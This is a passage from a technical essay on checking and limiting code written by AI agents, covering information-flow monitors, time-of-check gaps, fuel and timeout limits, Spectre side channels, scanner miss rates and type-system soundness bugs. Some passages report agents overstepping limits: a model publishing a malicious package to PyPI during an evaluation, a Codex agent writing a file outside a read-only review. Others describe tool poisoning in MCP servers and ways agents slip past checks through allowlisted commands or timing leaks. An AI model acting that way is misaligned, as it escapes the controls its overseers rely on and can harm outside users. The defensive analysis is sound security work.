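
| | Secret is 1 | Secret is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| After line 1 | `temp` is 1, labelled secret | `temp` is 0, labelled public |
| After line 2 | `public` is 0, labelled public | `public` is 1, labelled public |
| Line 3 | Outputs 0 | Outputs 1 |

The program outputs the opposite of the secret, yet `public` has a public label for either value of the secret. When the secret is 0, the monitor doesn't relabel `temp`, because the program skips the assignment that would have changed it. Garby and colleagues found the same kind of gap in CaMeL.

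A cleverer labelling rule can't solve this without giving something up. Russo and Sabelfeld prove that no purely dynamic monitor can be sound and also accept every program that a standard flow-sensitive type system accepts. Flow-sensitive means that labels can change, and purely dynamic means that the monitor doesn't examine later instructions or branches that the program doesn't take. The proof uses two harmless versions of the program:

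1. Remove the assignment from line 2. The new program always outputs 0, and the type system accepts it. The monitor must therefore let it finish when the secret is 1.
2. In that execution, the original program doesn't take the branch on line 2 either. The monitor can't tell the two programs apart, so it must also let the original output 0.
3. Now restore line 2 and remove the assignment from line 1. This program always outputs 1, and the type system accepts it too. The monitor must let it finish when the secret is 0.
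4. In that execution, the original program skips the assignment on line 1. The monitor again can't tell the difference and must let the original output 1.

The monitor has now allowed both executions of the original program, and together they reveal the secret.

A monitor can avoid this by being stricter than the type system or by doing some static analysis. In the hybrid design that Russo and Sabelfeld describe, the monitor examines the branch that the program doesn't take and labels as secret any variable that branch could have changed. In the example, `temp` becomes secret after line 1 and `public` after line 2, whatever the secret is, so the monitor can block the output. These hybrids can accept more programs than the type system and still be sound.

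The monitor can block an output by stopping the program, suppressing the output or replacing it with a default value. Replacing it is unsafe inside a branch on a secret, because the appearance of any output shows which branch the program took.

Flow checks can continue after the program starts without contradicting the proof. A monitor can analyse new code when it arrives, and *Tight Enforcement of Information-Release Policies for Dynamic Languages* presents a sound hybrid monitor that does this for web programs. The monitor needs access to the text of the branches that the program doesn't take.

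### Safe programs that a sound checker rejects

A static checker can examine both branches, but it can't decide information flow exactly either. Noninterference depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, so Rice's theorem applies. Sound checkers avoid this limit by allowing false alarms, in effect enforcing a stricter policy that is decidable. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a checker meant to accept only programs that eventually terminate. It could accept those that terminate within 100 steps and reject all others, including a harmless program that needs 101.

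Russo and Sabelfeld give an example for information flow:

```
secret = 0
if secret: public = 1
```

This program is safe because the first line overwrites the secret, so `public` never changes. A checker with fixed labels rejects it anyway, because the second line assigns to `public` inside a branch on `secret`. A flow-sensitive checker accepts it, since `secret` contains only a constant after the first line. But the flow-sensitive checker would reject this program:

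```
if secret == secret: public = 1
else:                public = 0
output(public)
```

The program always outputs 1, but the checker rejects it because the condition mentions a secret variable and the checker doesn't work out that the condition is always true. Someone could add a rule for this case, but any sound checker for an undecidable policy must still reject infinitely many safe programs. If there were only finitely many, adding them to a list of exceptions would make the checker exact, which is impossible for an undecidable policy.

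This can be expensive for an organisation with a lot of existing code, because programmers have to rewrite every safe program that the checker rejects. But an agent's user usually doesn't care which program the agent runs, as long as it does the task. If the checker rejects one version, the model can write another. In the last example, it could write `public = 1` without the condition. A false alarm then requires another attempt, but the user loses something only if the model can't find a version that the checker accepts.

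Some theory supports this. Russo and Sabelfeld cite Hunt and Sands, who showed that every program their flow-sensitive type system accepts can be automatically translated into an equivalent one that a simpler system with fixed labels accepts. In the example that begins with `secret = 0`, the program can put the zero in a new public variable and test that instead. The simpler checker therefore doesn't prevent any computation that the more complex one would allow. Unlike the automatic translation, a language model may fail to find an equivalent program, or may write a program that passes the check but does the task wrong.

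The model can also supply a proof with its program, as in proof-carrying code. Hamlen and colleagues point out that some policies that are undecidable for programs alone are decidable for programs paired with proofs. The checker still rejects a safe program if the proof is missing or wrong.

When compliance depends on a value known only at run time, the model can add a check of that value to the program, as eBPF programmers do. But if the task requires a forbidden action, such as sending a confidential contract to an outsider, the checker should reject every version of the program.

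Whether it is safe to let a model keep rewriting a rejected program depends on the checker. A sound checker never accepts a program that violates the policy, however many versions the model submits. A code scanner only looks for known patterns, so each new version is another chance for the model to produce harmful code that the scanner misses.

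## What can only be known or limited during execution

A sound checker can safely evaluate any number of versions of a program, but only before they run. Files may change and permissions may end before the accepted version uses them. The program may also run longer than expected, start unchecked programs, or leak information through its running time.

### When facts change after the check

Approval at one time, t1, doesn't guarantee that an action is still allowed at a later time, t2, when the program carries it out:

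```
the check establishes:   allowed(action, state at t1)
the policy requires:     allowed(action, state at t2)
```

The second line follows from the first only if nothing relevant changes in between. If something relevant can change, the program has a time-of-check to time-of-use vulnerability. Runtime checks also come before the action, so they can have this problem too, although the gap is usually much shorter.

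File paths are a common example. Suppose a library checks that a requested path lies inside the contracts directory and then opens the file by name. Between these two steps, another process could replace the file with a link to a file outside the directory, which the library would then open even though its check was correct when it ran. A safer library opens the file first, checks where the opened file is, and reads only through that open handle. Replacing the file at that path then doesn't affect what the library reads, because the handle stays attached to the original file. Another process could still edit that file's contents.

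Databases can close the gap by combining the check with the action:

1. The program reads a customer's record, which is at version 7, and decides to change the address.
2. Another process updates the record, which is now at version 8.
3. The program asks the database to write the new address only if the record is still at version 7.
4. The database refuses. The program has to read the record again and reconsider the change.

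The database compares the versions and writes the address in one operation, so the record can't change between the comparison and the write. This works only for resources that offer such an operation, and ordinary email doesn't.

Permissions can also change during a run. TACIT's types determine when access ends from the structure of the program, so they can't account for a user changing her mind halfway through. To let her withdraw access early, a library would have to check the permission at every use. Similarly, a program that emails a project team should look up each recipient just before sending, in case someone has left the team. A message could then reach a former member only if that person left between the lookup and the sending. The program still can't recall messages it has already sent.

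Agents that request one tool call at a time leave a longer gap between a check and the action that depends on it, because the model has to produce another output in between. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 66 realistic tasks to study this problem. It tests three defences, which are rewriting prompts, monitoring whether the state has changed, and fusing the check and the action into one tool call. Together, they reduced the rate of vulnerabilities in the agents' runs from 12 to 8 per cent. Fusing the two steps removes the gap between them whatever the model does, while rewriting a prompt can only make a safer sequence of calls more likely.

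The gap can also occur within a single step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines agents that operate a web browser. An agent chooses a button to click, but the page changes before the click arrives, so the same click does something else. The study found this problem in ten open-source browser agents and on many real websites, according to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). Checking the page again just before the click would help, but the agent can't stop the page from changing after that check.

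Sometimes a check relies on an assumption that was never true. Tan and colleagues cite an Anthropic report of a cybersecurity evaluation in which the instructions described the environment as an offline simulation, but a configuration error had left the public internet reachable. The model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and it affected outside users. A checker that relied on this description could have accepted the upload as harmless. Only a control on the real network connection could have stopped it.

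### Fuel and timeouts

A checker can prove in advance that some programs will end, as the eBPF verifier does, but only by restricting their loops, and many useful programs need loops that wait for a server or repeat a step until it succeeds. A proof that a program ends may also be of little use, since the program could still take a year. The contracts program ends if `diff` and `summarise` do, but its running time depends on the number and length of the contracts.

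Runtime limits work for programs whose running time nobody can predict. Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly programs, offers two such limits. One gives the program a supply of "fuel" that its instructions use up. In an archived discussion from the Bytecode Alliance (2022), the organisation behind Wasmtime, a developer explains that almost every instruction uses one unit. If one pass of a loop takes six instructions, the compiled program works roughly like this:

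```
fuel = 10000                     # set by the application
for each number in the array:
    fuel = fuel - 6              # inserted
    if fuel < 0: stop            # inserted
    total = total + number
```

1. The application that runs the program sets the fuel to 10,000 units.
2. Wasmtime inserts the subtraction and the test when it compiles the program.
3. After 1,666 passes, the loop has used 9,996 units and 4 remain.
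4. The next pass needs 6 units, so the program stops before adding another number.

The other limit follows the clock. cfallin (2022), in *Add epoch-based interruption for coop*, the proposal that introduced it, describes a shared counter called an epoch:

1. The application sets the epoch at which the program must stop.
2. A separate thread waits for the chosen time and then increases the counter.
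3. The program compares the counter with its deadline whenever it enters a function or repeats a loop.
4. Once the counter reaches the deadline, the next comparison interrupts the program.

Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution* reports a slowdown of around 10 per cent from epochs and a larger one from fuel. However, a program given the same inputs and the same amount of fuel stops at the same instruction every time, unless something else about it varies. With epochs, the program may stop at different points in different runs, or finish in one run and not in another.

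| | Static bound | Fuel | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs covered | Those whose loops the checker can bound | Any WebAssembly program | Any WebAssembly program |
| What it limits | Steps, for every possible input | Instructions in this run | Elapsed time in this run |
| Cost during the run | None | Higher than epochs | Around 10 per cent |
| Can it stop a program halfway? | No | Yes, at a repeatable point | Yes, at a point that varies |

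The choice between these methods depends partly on what happens if the program stops halfway. The contracts program writes its summary at the end, so stopping it early leaves no summary but does no other damage. Stopping a program that moves files one at a time could leave half of them in the old place. A static bound avoids this problem. Wasmtime's documentation page *Enum Timeout* includes an option to run a program with no timeout if something else guarantees that it won't loop forever.

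Neither runtime limit covers time spent waiting for other software. If the contracts program calls `summarise` and waits a minute for the reply, it executes almost no instructions, so it uses almost no fuel. Epochs don't interrupt the wait either, because the program checks the epoch itself and can't do so until the call returns. The application needs a separate time limit for each outside call.

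### Memory, money and number of calls

A program can request more memory while it runs, and whether the machine has any to spare depends on what else is running. Wasmtime's *Deterministic Wasm Execution* suggests using a small validator to reject every program whose memory could grow. The machine then has to provide all the memory at the start, and if it can't, the program fails before executing anything. This wastes memory when a program needs less than its maximum, and it excludes programs whose maximum memory use can't be determined in advance.

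The software must keep a running total of spending, because the price of a model call depends on the length of text that may not exist yet. If the budget is $5 and the program has spent $4.80, a call that could cost up to $0.30 must not start, even if it would probably cost less. The software should reserve each call's maximum price before the call starts and release the unused part afterwards. Otherwise, two simultaneous calls could each pass the budget check and together exceed the budget. This is another gap between a check and a use, and the software can close it by checking the budget and reserving the money in a single step.

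A limit also has to apply to the right unit of work. Schwarzl and Pedersen, in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, tested a service that runs customers' programs on Cloudflare's servers. At the time, each invocation of a program could use 30 seconds of processor time and make 1,000 outgoing requests. But each message on an open connection counted as a new invocation and reset these limits, so the researchers could keep one program running for more than 20 hours. An agent system would have the same problem if it limited each snippet of code but not the whole task.

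### Programs that the checker never examined

TACIT lets an agent run outside commands from a list that an administrator approves. Odersky and colleagues write that the static guarantee then "degrades to that of the underlying allowlist". The reason is that the compiler checks only the agent's own code. Once that code starts a command, everything the command does counts as an effect of the program:

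```
effects(program)  ⊆  effects(granted capabilities) ∪ effects(allowed commands)
```

The types limit the first set on the right. The second set depends on each command's code and on what the operating system lets the command do. For example, if a permitted command can open the contracts directory, it can read a contract as an ordinary file, without the `Classified` wrapper. The command's output is then ordinary text, which the agent's program could print or send.

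It may also be hard to tell from the names on the list what the commands can do. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific, safe commands and give `git diff` and `sbt` as examples. `git diff` normally just shows the changes between versions of a file. `sbt` builds Scala projects by executing instructions in their build files. If the agent can edit those files, permission to run `sbt` lets it run almost anything. Configuration files can also cause commands to run. Odersky and colleagues cite research by the security company Check Point, which used malicious repository settings to run commands without the user noticing.

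A sandbox around the command can limit the damage, for example by blocking access to the contracts directory and the network while `sbt` runs. But it also has to permit whatever `sbt` needs for the task, and a malicious build file could misuse that access.

A native library (compiled machine code that a program calls directly) can be riskier than a separate command, because it shares the program's memory. The compiler checks the declared types of the library's functions, but not their machine code. A faulty function could overwrite any value in the process, even one the type system protects. A sandbox around the whole process can stop the library from reaching forbidden files, but it can't protect the program's data from the library.

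The checker can verify the form of a request to a remote service, and the runtime can verify the form of the reply, but neither can examine what the service does with the data. Many agents find and call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The survey of coding-agent security reports on a study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers, in which about 7.2 per cent had conventional vulnerabilities and 5.5 per cent had tool poisoning, meaning malicious instructions in a tool's description. A remote tool can also change after a user has approved it, so an earlier inspection of its code doesn't guarantee how it behaves now.

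Tools can have effects that nobody thinks to check. Tan and colleagues cite a report in which a Codex agent, assigned to review code without changing it, called an image generator that saved an unrelated picture outside the repository. The repository was unchanged, so anyone who inspected only that would have concluded that the agent had written nothing.

Code that arrives late is easier to handle if all of it passes through the checker, as each new snippet does in TACIT and LACUNA. But a package downloaded from the internet may be in another language or have no source code. In that case, the software can compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the package with that of a reviewed version. A match shows that the package hasn't changed since the review, but the reviewer may have missed something.

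### Leaks through timing and termination

Even if every component stays within its permissions, a program can reveal a secret by how long it takes to run. This is a side channel, a way for information to leak through timing, termination or hardware state instead of ordinary outputs. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that TACIT doesn't prevent such leaks. For example, a pure function inside `map` could do a long calculation if a contract contains a penalty clause and return at once if it doesn't. The result stays in its wrapper, but the agent can detect the delay.

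Each run may leak only one bit, but an agent that can run code repeatedly can collect many. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities (2²⁰).

Limits on time and fuel don't prevent this leak and can add another, since a program may run out of fuel only when the secret is true. An observer who can tell only which of k possible moments a run ended at learns at most log₂ k bits from the timing. That is about 6 bits for 60 possible moments and zero for one, so the software could hold back every reply, including error messages, until a fixed time has passed. Every run would then take as long as the slowest one allowed, which is a heavy burden for an agent that runs many short snippets. Limiting how many times the agent may process the same secret is less burdensome, but it only slows the leak.

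### Leaks from work that never officially happened

Another side channel comes from the processor. When a program reaches a branch, the value that decides it may still be on its way from memory. The processor guesses the outcome and continues without waiting, which is called speculative execution. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the results, but any data that the discarded work loaded into the cache, a small store of recently used memory, stays there. The program can later detect this data because reading from the cache is faster.

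A processor may speculatively read memory that a correct bounds check is meant to protect. Suppose a program checks that `i` is no greater than 9 before reading position `i` of a ten-element array. If `i` is 12, the program will not carry out the read, but the processor may still read position 12 speculatively before the check is complete. In January 2018, researchers disclosed attacks based on this behaviour under the name Spectre.

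McIlroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019), in *Spectre is here to stay*, explain why a proof about the program doesn't help. They worked at Google on V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Their model separates the state that a program is supposed to have, σ, from the full state of the hardware, μ, which includes the cache. A function R gives the program state for each hardware state, and many hardware states can share one program state. Let μ₀ and μ₁ be the hardware states after a program has handled a secret bit of 0 or 1:

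```
R(μ₀) = R(μ₁) = σ      but      time(μ₀) ≠ time(μ₁)
```

Here `time` is how long a later operation takes. A type system's guarantee covers only σ, so it treats the two cases as identical, but a program with a clock can distinguish them.

McIlroy and colleagues concluded that on most processors of the time, in most languages that provide a clock, a well-typed program could read any memory in its own process. They built demonstrations in C++, JavaScript and WebAssembly. The JavaScript version read more than 10 bytes per second, even with an imprecise clock. Such attacks can only read memory, so they break guarantees of confidentiality but don't affect a proof that a program never writes outside the summary file.

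They also tried to repair V8 in software and measured the cost on Octane, a JavaScript benchmark:

| Defence | Effect on running time |
|---|---|
| Stop speculation at every branch | 2.8 times as long |
| Replace indirect jumps with a safer sequence | 1.52 times as long |
| Force array positions into range, even during speculation | 10 per cent slowdown |
| Extend this protection to other conditional checks | 19 per cent slowdown |

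None of these defences covers every variant of the attack. In one variant, the processor reads an old value from memory before an earlier write has taken effect, and the researchers found no effective software remedy. Making the clock less precise doesn't work either, because a program can repeat and amplify a small timing difference until it is measurable even with a crude clock. The defences were also fragile, and an optimisation that an engineer added to V8's compiler unintentionally removed some of them.

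Chrome's developers therefore stopped relying on the language to keep one website's data from another. Google (2018) recommended keeping sensitive data out of the process that runs untrusted code. Chrome's Site Isolation does this by running different sites in separate processes. A malicious page may still be able to read everything in its own process, but other sites' data should no longer be there.

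The argument applies in principle to TACIT, which runs the agent's compiled code in the same process that holds the wrapped contracts. McIlroy and colleagues didn't test Scala, and Odersky and colleagues exclude side channels from their guarantee. A more cautious design could keep the contracts in a second process and send that process only the functions meant for `map`. The agent's other code would then have no contract text in its memory, though the functions could still leak information through timing.

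### How complete is process isolation?

Separate processes make these attacks harder, but they aren't a complete defence. *Spectre is here to stay* covers only attacks within one process. The original paper, *Spectre Attacks* (2018), had already listed process separation and containers among the mechanisms whose assumptions speculative execution violates. Cloudflare's *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) says that neither separate processes nor virtual machines are a complete defence, and that the realistic aim is to make attacks take too much effort to be worthwhile.

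Cloudflare runs tens of thousands of customers' programs in a single process and relies on V8 to keep them apart, because separate processes would start more slowly and use more memory. It monitors programs for signs of an attack and moves suspicious ones to their own process. In research from 2024 and early 2025, Schwarzl and Pedersen still leaked a planted secret from one of their own programs to another on the live service, at up to 12 bits per second. The monitoring failed partly because it isolated a program only after an invocation had finished, and the researchers' invocations could last for hours.

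Cloudflare has since fixed this weakness and found no sign that anyone had exploited it in the previous three years. In September 2025, it also began using a processor feature that blocks one program from reading another's memory within the same process. Schwarzl and Pedersen say this reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

The question matters for agents because Cloudflare now sells the same kind of isolation for AI-generated code. According to *Cloudflare Says Containers Are Too Slow for AI Agent Sandboxing*, the company claims its sandboxes start about 100 times faster than a container. That speed may justify sharing a process with strangers' programs when the data is public, but sharing is harder to justify when the process also holds confidential contracts.

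Researchers continue to find problems in processor defences. To protect the kernel from other programs, current defences clear the processor's record of past branches, which attackers could otherwise use to steer its predictions. *TONTOU*, by Trujillo and Yan, shows that an attacker can sometimes corrupt the record again after it is cleared and before the processor uses it. This resembles the gap between testing a file path and opening the file. Trujillo and Yan tested four generations of Intel and AMD processors and caused wrong predictions on both companies' chips, according to MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past computer processor defenses*.

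Intel and AMD consider the problem limited. Intel's *TONTOU* (2026) relates it to known attacks covered by Intel's existing guidance and reports no complete real-world attack on Intel processors. AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) attributes it to how Linux implements one defence. VUSec's *Training Solo* describes other attacks that work even if programs are perfectly isolated from each other, because they use only the victim's own code to mislead the processor. Manufacturers have issued patches for these attacks.

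These attacks require detailed knowledge of the processor, so a manipulated agent is probably more likely to leak a contract through a permitted email than through such an attack. If the data justifies the expense, it is safest to run untrusted code on a separate machine, because the code then shares no memory or processor with the secrets.

### What neither stage covers

A program can pass every check and still give a wrong answer. In ETAS, a successful request to a model may return any value that fits the declared format. If the format requires a list of changed contract clauses, the runtime can reject a reply that isn't a list, but it will accept a list that leaves out the most important change. Detecting the omission would require another way to find the right answer, such as having a person read the contracts.

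The table combines the strongest of the mechanisms described so far, so no single system provides all of it.

| Property | Proved before execution | Checked or limited during execution | Covered by neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| File access | The program opens files only through the library | The real location of each file when it opens | False information in a permitted file |
| Recipients | Every message goes through the mail function | The actual address, against the current list | A listed person who misuses the message |
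| Permissions | Access can't outlast its block | Whether the permission is still valid at each use | Harm done before the user withdrew it |
| Time and memory | Limits for restricted programs | Fuel, timeouts and memory limits | Whether the result is worth the resources |
| Money and calls | Every paid call goes through the counter | The total for the whole task, reserved in advance | Money wasted within the budget |
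| Outside commands | Only listed commands can start | The files and network addresses each can reach | Harm within those limits |
| Code that arrives later | Nothing, until the code exists | A full check before each new piece runs | Mistakes in code that a reviewer approved |
| Secrets in ordinary outputs | Types keep them in the wrapper | Labels, and redaction when the program prints | What an authorised reader does with them |
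| Secrets in timing or hardware | Little on ordinary processors | Fixed reply times and separate processes | Remaining leaks through shared hardware |
| Correct answer | The type of the result | The format of the actual result | A wrong answer in the right format |

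## How often code that passed a check has proved unsafe

Code scanners are expected to miss some unsafe programs. If a sound checker accepts an unsafe program, however, there is a mistake in the checker, the theory behind it, or a component it relies on. Researchers have found many cases of both kinds, but have measured their frequency only for scanners.

### Python files with no scanner findings

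Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, tested whether attackers could exploit Python code that two common scanners had passed. Bandit looks for security weaknesses specific to Python, and Semgrep applies rules for a wider range of patterns. The study began with 1,355 files from three public collections and worked in three stages:

1. Both scanners examined every file. A single finding from either was enough to exclude a file, which removed 701 and left 654.
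2. A small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, read each remaining file and looked for weaknesses listed in a public catalogue of software flaws. It did this five times per file. A suspected weakness became a candidate if it appeared in at least three runs, which gave 394 candidates in 235 files.
3. The same model, with different instructions, wrote test attacks for each candidate and ran them in a container without network access. A candidate counted as confirmed if at least three of five attempts produced evidence of the weakness during execution, such as access to a file that should have been out of reach.

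The model confirmed 120 candidates in 83 files, or 12.7 per cent of the 654 files the scanners had passed. Including another 20 candidates with partial evidence raises this to 95 files, or 14.5 per cent. The attacks produced no evidence for 208 candidates, and 46 could not be tested reliably in the container.

| Collection | Files at the start | Contents | Candidates | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
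| RedCode | 810 | Adversarial scenarios for code agents | 315 | 106 (33.7%) |
| CyberNative | 424 | Vulnerable code written by language models | 42 | 12 (28.6%) |
| SecurityEval | 121 | Programming tasks chosen to test security | 37 | 2 (5.4%) |

The true rate among these files is probably higher than 12.7 per cent. The model flagged nothing in 419 of them, so nobody attacked those, and a failed attack doesn't prove that a file is safe. Ordinary code probably has a lower rate, because these collections concentrate on dangerous code. RedCode alone supplied 88 per cent of the confirmed cases.

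The confirmations are also less independent than they look, because one model both proposed and tested each weakness and no human analyst reviewed the results. The model confirmed all 29 candidates in two categories of weak randomness, where the test often only has to show that a random number generator is unsuitable for cryptography, which is clear from the program text. The most common confirmed weakness was excessive use of resources, which is often less serious than a leak. The model confirmed no cases of code injection.

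A more robust finding is that the scanners missed whole categories of flaw. Neither reported a weak password hash or a missing authorisation check in any of the 1,355 files, yet the later stages confirmed nine weak hashes and six missing checks. Pourleyli and colleagues used Semgrep's automatic rule selection, so other rules might have caught some of these. But the scanners took only 77 seconds, while the model's two stages took almost 29 hours.

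### Two ways to measure what scanners miss

The share of passed files that are unsafe is different from a scanner's miss rate:

```
miss rate                  =  unsafe files passed / all unsafe files
unsafe share of passed     =  unsafe files passed / all files passed
```

Calculating the miss rate requires finding the unsafe files without relying on the scanner. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, did this by hand for 1,080 Python programs written by GPT-4o. The model attempted 108 tasks ten times each, and each task targeted one weakness. One reviewer examined every program, and a second independently examined one program per task. They found the targeted weakness in 39 per cent of the programs.

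Semgrep missed 46 per cent of the vulnerable programs, and CodeQL, which can follow data from one function to another, missed 66 per cent. Semgrep passed 60 per cent of all the programs, close to the 61 per cent that were secure, but these were often different programs. About half of Semgrep's warnings were false alarms.

These figures imply that about three in ten of the programs that either scanner passed were vulnerable. That share depends on how common the weakness is. If only 4 per cent of programs had it, and Semgrep's error rates on vulnerable and secure programs stayed the same, about 3 per cent of the programs it passed would be vulnerable, though it would still miss 46 per cent of the vulnerable ones. The study covers only one older model and one language, and a program that the reviewers labelled secure may have had some other weakness.

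A much higher miss rate comes from Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*. They used the theorem prover Z3 to find errors in 250 programs by five models, and six scanners missed 88 of the 90 errors it found. The scanners flagged the other two programs because of a different risky function. Blain and Noiseux founded the company whose tool decided what counted as an error, so this is not an independent comparison. Most of the programs with these errors were in C, and many of the errors involved a line like this:

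```
array = malloc(n * sizeof(int))
```

The line reserves memory for `n` integers of 4 bytes each. If the computer multiplies in 32-bit arithmetic and `n` is 2³⁰ + 1, the product is 2³² + 4, which wraps around to 4. The program then reserves 4 bytes for more than a billion integers and later writes far past the end of that memory. Z3 can find such a value because it models the arithmetic, while a scanner processes the line as ordinary C.

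But Z3 showed only that some value of `n` causes the overflow. It let `n` take any value, although the rest of a program might keep it small. Most current computers also do this multiplication in 64 bits, where 2³² + 4 fits easily. Blain and Noiseux chose seven findings to test and triggered six, which confirms those six but not the other 84 or so.

### Why a scanner finds nothing

A scanner can recognise a dangerous function call more easily than a missing check. According to *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), pattern-based rules can't detect flaws in business logic, missing authorisation checks, or vulnerabilities that depend on what happens at run time. Firouzi and Ghafari describe a program meant to restrict redirects to one website. It tests the web address against a pattern but never checks the host name, so some addresses that lead elsewhere pass. GPT-4o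 often presented this code as secure, and neither scanner flagged it.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) includes a generated program with a command injection vulnerability that the scanner CodeQL misses with both its default and its extended rules for that category. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 published scanners, reports that many of them approximate a program's behaviour or can't handle dynamic language features. Only 11.8 per cent of the papers it covers claim to have found a vulnerability that an attacker could exploit. The presence or absence of a warning is therefore weak evidence of whether code is safe.

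*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) points out that letting an agent rewrite its program in response to a scanner's warnings can reward superficial changes that silence a warning without fixing the flaw. A second language model could review the code instead. When Blain and Noiseux returned 89 flawed programs to the models that wrote them, the models found 70 of the flaws. But every program was flawed, so a model that labelled everything vulnerable would have scored 100 per cent.

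All these studies mainly cover code that an outsider could attack, but an agent's program may carry out an attack itself. The contracts program could email a contract to a stranger with one correct call to a permitted function. That call wouldn't match any weakness in the usual catalogue, so a scanner would need a rule about this particular data and recipient to flag it. The miss rates above therefore don't apply directly to violations of an agent's policy, and the miss rate is probably higher for a program that somebody has deliberately disguised.

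### A hole in Java's and Scala's types

A sound checker should never pass unsafe code. Java and Scala contained the same kind of mistake for at least twelve years, starting in 2004, when Java gained generic types and Scala was first released publicly. *Java and Scala's Type Systems are Unsound* (Amin and Tate, 2016) presented short programs that turn a value of any type into any other, such as a number into text, without using a cast. The compilers accepted these programs, as the language rules required. Someone had found the Scala version in 2008, but the developers postponed a repair and nobody recognised its wider importance.

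The mistake concerns values that serve as evidence about types. Suppose a type can have values only if every number is also a piece of text. The compiler lets a program that holds such a value use numbers as text. This would be safe if the program had to construct the value first, because no program can. But both languages allowed null, the marker for a missing value, to stand in for a value of any such type, so a program could use null instead and the compiler would let it treat numbers as text.

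By then, researchers had written many soundness proofs for Java. To keep the proofs manageable, they used small models of the language, and the most influential model left out null. Later researchers extended it with the features involved in the problem but still left out null because it seemed uninteresting, so the problem couldn't arise in the languages their proofs covered. Amin and Tate showed that two of these extended models are incompatible with null.

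The damage was limited because the Java virtual machine doesn't rely on generic types. The compiler removes them and inserts casts that the machine checks during execution. When the program tries to use the number as text, the cast fails and the program stops.

TACIT couldn't count on run-time casts for this protection. Capture sets exist only during compilation, so at run time a function that writes to a file looks the same as a pure one. If a hole in the type system let an agent pass a file-writing function to `map`, no cast would fail and the secret could leak.

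This hole is harder to exploit in TACIT. Odersky and colleagues explain that its safe mode requires explicit nulls, so a type allows null only where this is declared explicitly. The step that uses null as evidence therefore fails to compile. Some nulls can still get through. Amin and Tate give a Java program that never mentions null but reads a field before anything has been stored in it. Scala's documentation warns that explicit nulls leave a similar gap for uninitialised fields.

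Java has been only partly fixed. *Wildcards Need Witness Protection* (2022) reports that newer compilers rejected the simplest example but Java 17 still accepted some of the more complicated ones. It proposes a change to the type rules and proves the changed rules sound for a small model. In February 2023, an Oracle engineer confirmed a bug of this kind in Java 19 and identified it as a duplicate of one already on file (Cimadamore, *Bug Report*, 2023).

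Removing null wouldn't be enough to make a language's type system sound. Kotlin, a newer language for the Java virtual machine, has types that show whether a value can be null, but *Kotlin's Type System is (Also) Unsound* (2024) found that its type system is unsound for a different reason.

A compiler can also depart from correct rules, so a proof about a language's specification does not rule out errors in its compiler. OpenJDK, the project that develops Java, recorded a case in which the standard compiler accepted a program that failed at run time, while Eclipse's compiler rejected it. Another OpenJDK entry describes a check on generic types that differs from the rule in the language specification.

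### Errors in the eBPF verifier

A mistake in the eBPF verifier has worse consequences, because an accepted program runs inside the Linux kernel with few further checks. Many of the known mistakes involve calculating the range of values a number can have. If the verifier wrongly calculates that a number is between 0 and 9, it will let the program use that number to index a ten-element array, and the program can then read or change kernel memory outside the array.

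Researchers found exploitable errors of this type in 2020 and 2021, both in how the verifier tracked the results of 32-bit operations. In 2023, Google engineers disclosed an error in path pruning, which saves time by skipping paths that seem equivalent to ones already examined. The verifier sometimes skipped a path that was different and unsafe.

In 2024, Hao Sun and Zhendong Su of ETH Zurich reported 15 previously unknown logic errors in the verifier, all found within a month. Their method runs a program that the verifier has accepted, records values that occur, and adds tests to the program that should pass only if the verifier's estimate includes those values. If the estimate omits a value that occurred, the verifier's analysis is wrong. Kernel developers had fixed ten of the errors by publication, and two could give an ordinary user control over the machine.

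By default, many Linux distributions now let only privileged users load eBPF programs. This excludes most untrusted authors, so the verifier mainly protects the kernel from administrators' mistakes. If the verifier were used to check an AI agent's code, it would also have to withstand deliberate attacks.

### Mistakes after a correct check

WebAssembly's validator is much simpler than the eBPF verifier, and in 2018 Conrad Watt published a computer-checked proof that its rules are sound. He found several errors in the draft specification while writing the proof. But a compiler still has to translate the validated program into machine code, and the translation can introduce a violation that wasn't in the program.

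Cranelift, the compiler that Wasmtime uses, has turned validated programs into unsafe code. An error disclosed in 2021 corrupted some numbers while the program stored them temporarily. Another, from 2023, miscalculated certain memory addresses on common Intel and AMD processors, so a program could read and write outside its own block of memory. In both cases the validation was correct, but the compiled program lacked the boundary that validation relied on.

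Library code wrongly declared safe causes a similar problem. Rust, a language designed for memory safety, lets programmers mark sections of code as unsafe and wrap them in functions that other code can call freely. The compiler does not verify that these wrappers are safe. In 2021, an analysis tool called Rudra scanned about 43,000 Rust packages and found 264 previously unknown memory-safety bugs, many of them in such wrappers.

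In TACIT, the `@assumeSafe` mark depends on the same kind of promise. Safe mode also relies on the compiler's list of standard library code that agents may use, which includes most of Scala's main package but not its global print functions. Some entries are only partly allowed, so an agent may refer to Java's `Class` but not call the methods that perform reflection. If the list included one function with a hidden effect, every agent's program could call it inside `map`, and the compiler would still treat the result as pure.

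### When the check itself runs code

In many languages, a program can contain code that runs while the program is being compiled. A macro is code that the compiler executes to generate more source code. Build scripts run even earlier, to download libraries or prepare files. Rust and Scala have macros, and Python and JavaScript packages can run scripts during installation.

Suppose an agent submits a whole project for checking:

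1. The build tool opens the project's build file, which is itself a program, and runs it.
2. The compiler reaches a macro and runs it to obtain the rest of the source code.
3. The compiler checks the complete program, finds a forbidden operation and rejects it.

The check runs the build file and the macro before it rejects the program, so the rejection comes too late to prevent anything they do. Both run with the permissions of the build process, which on a developer's machine may include access to the network and stored passwords.

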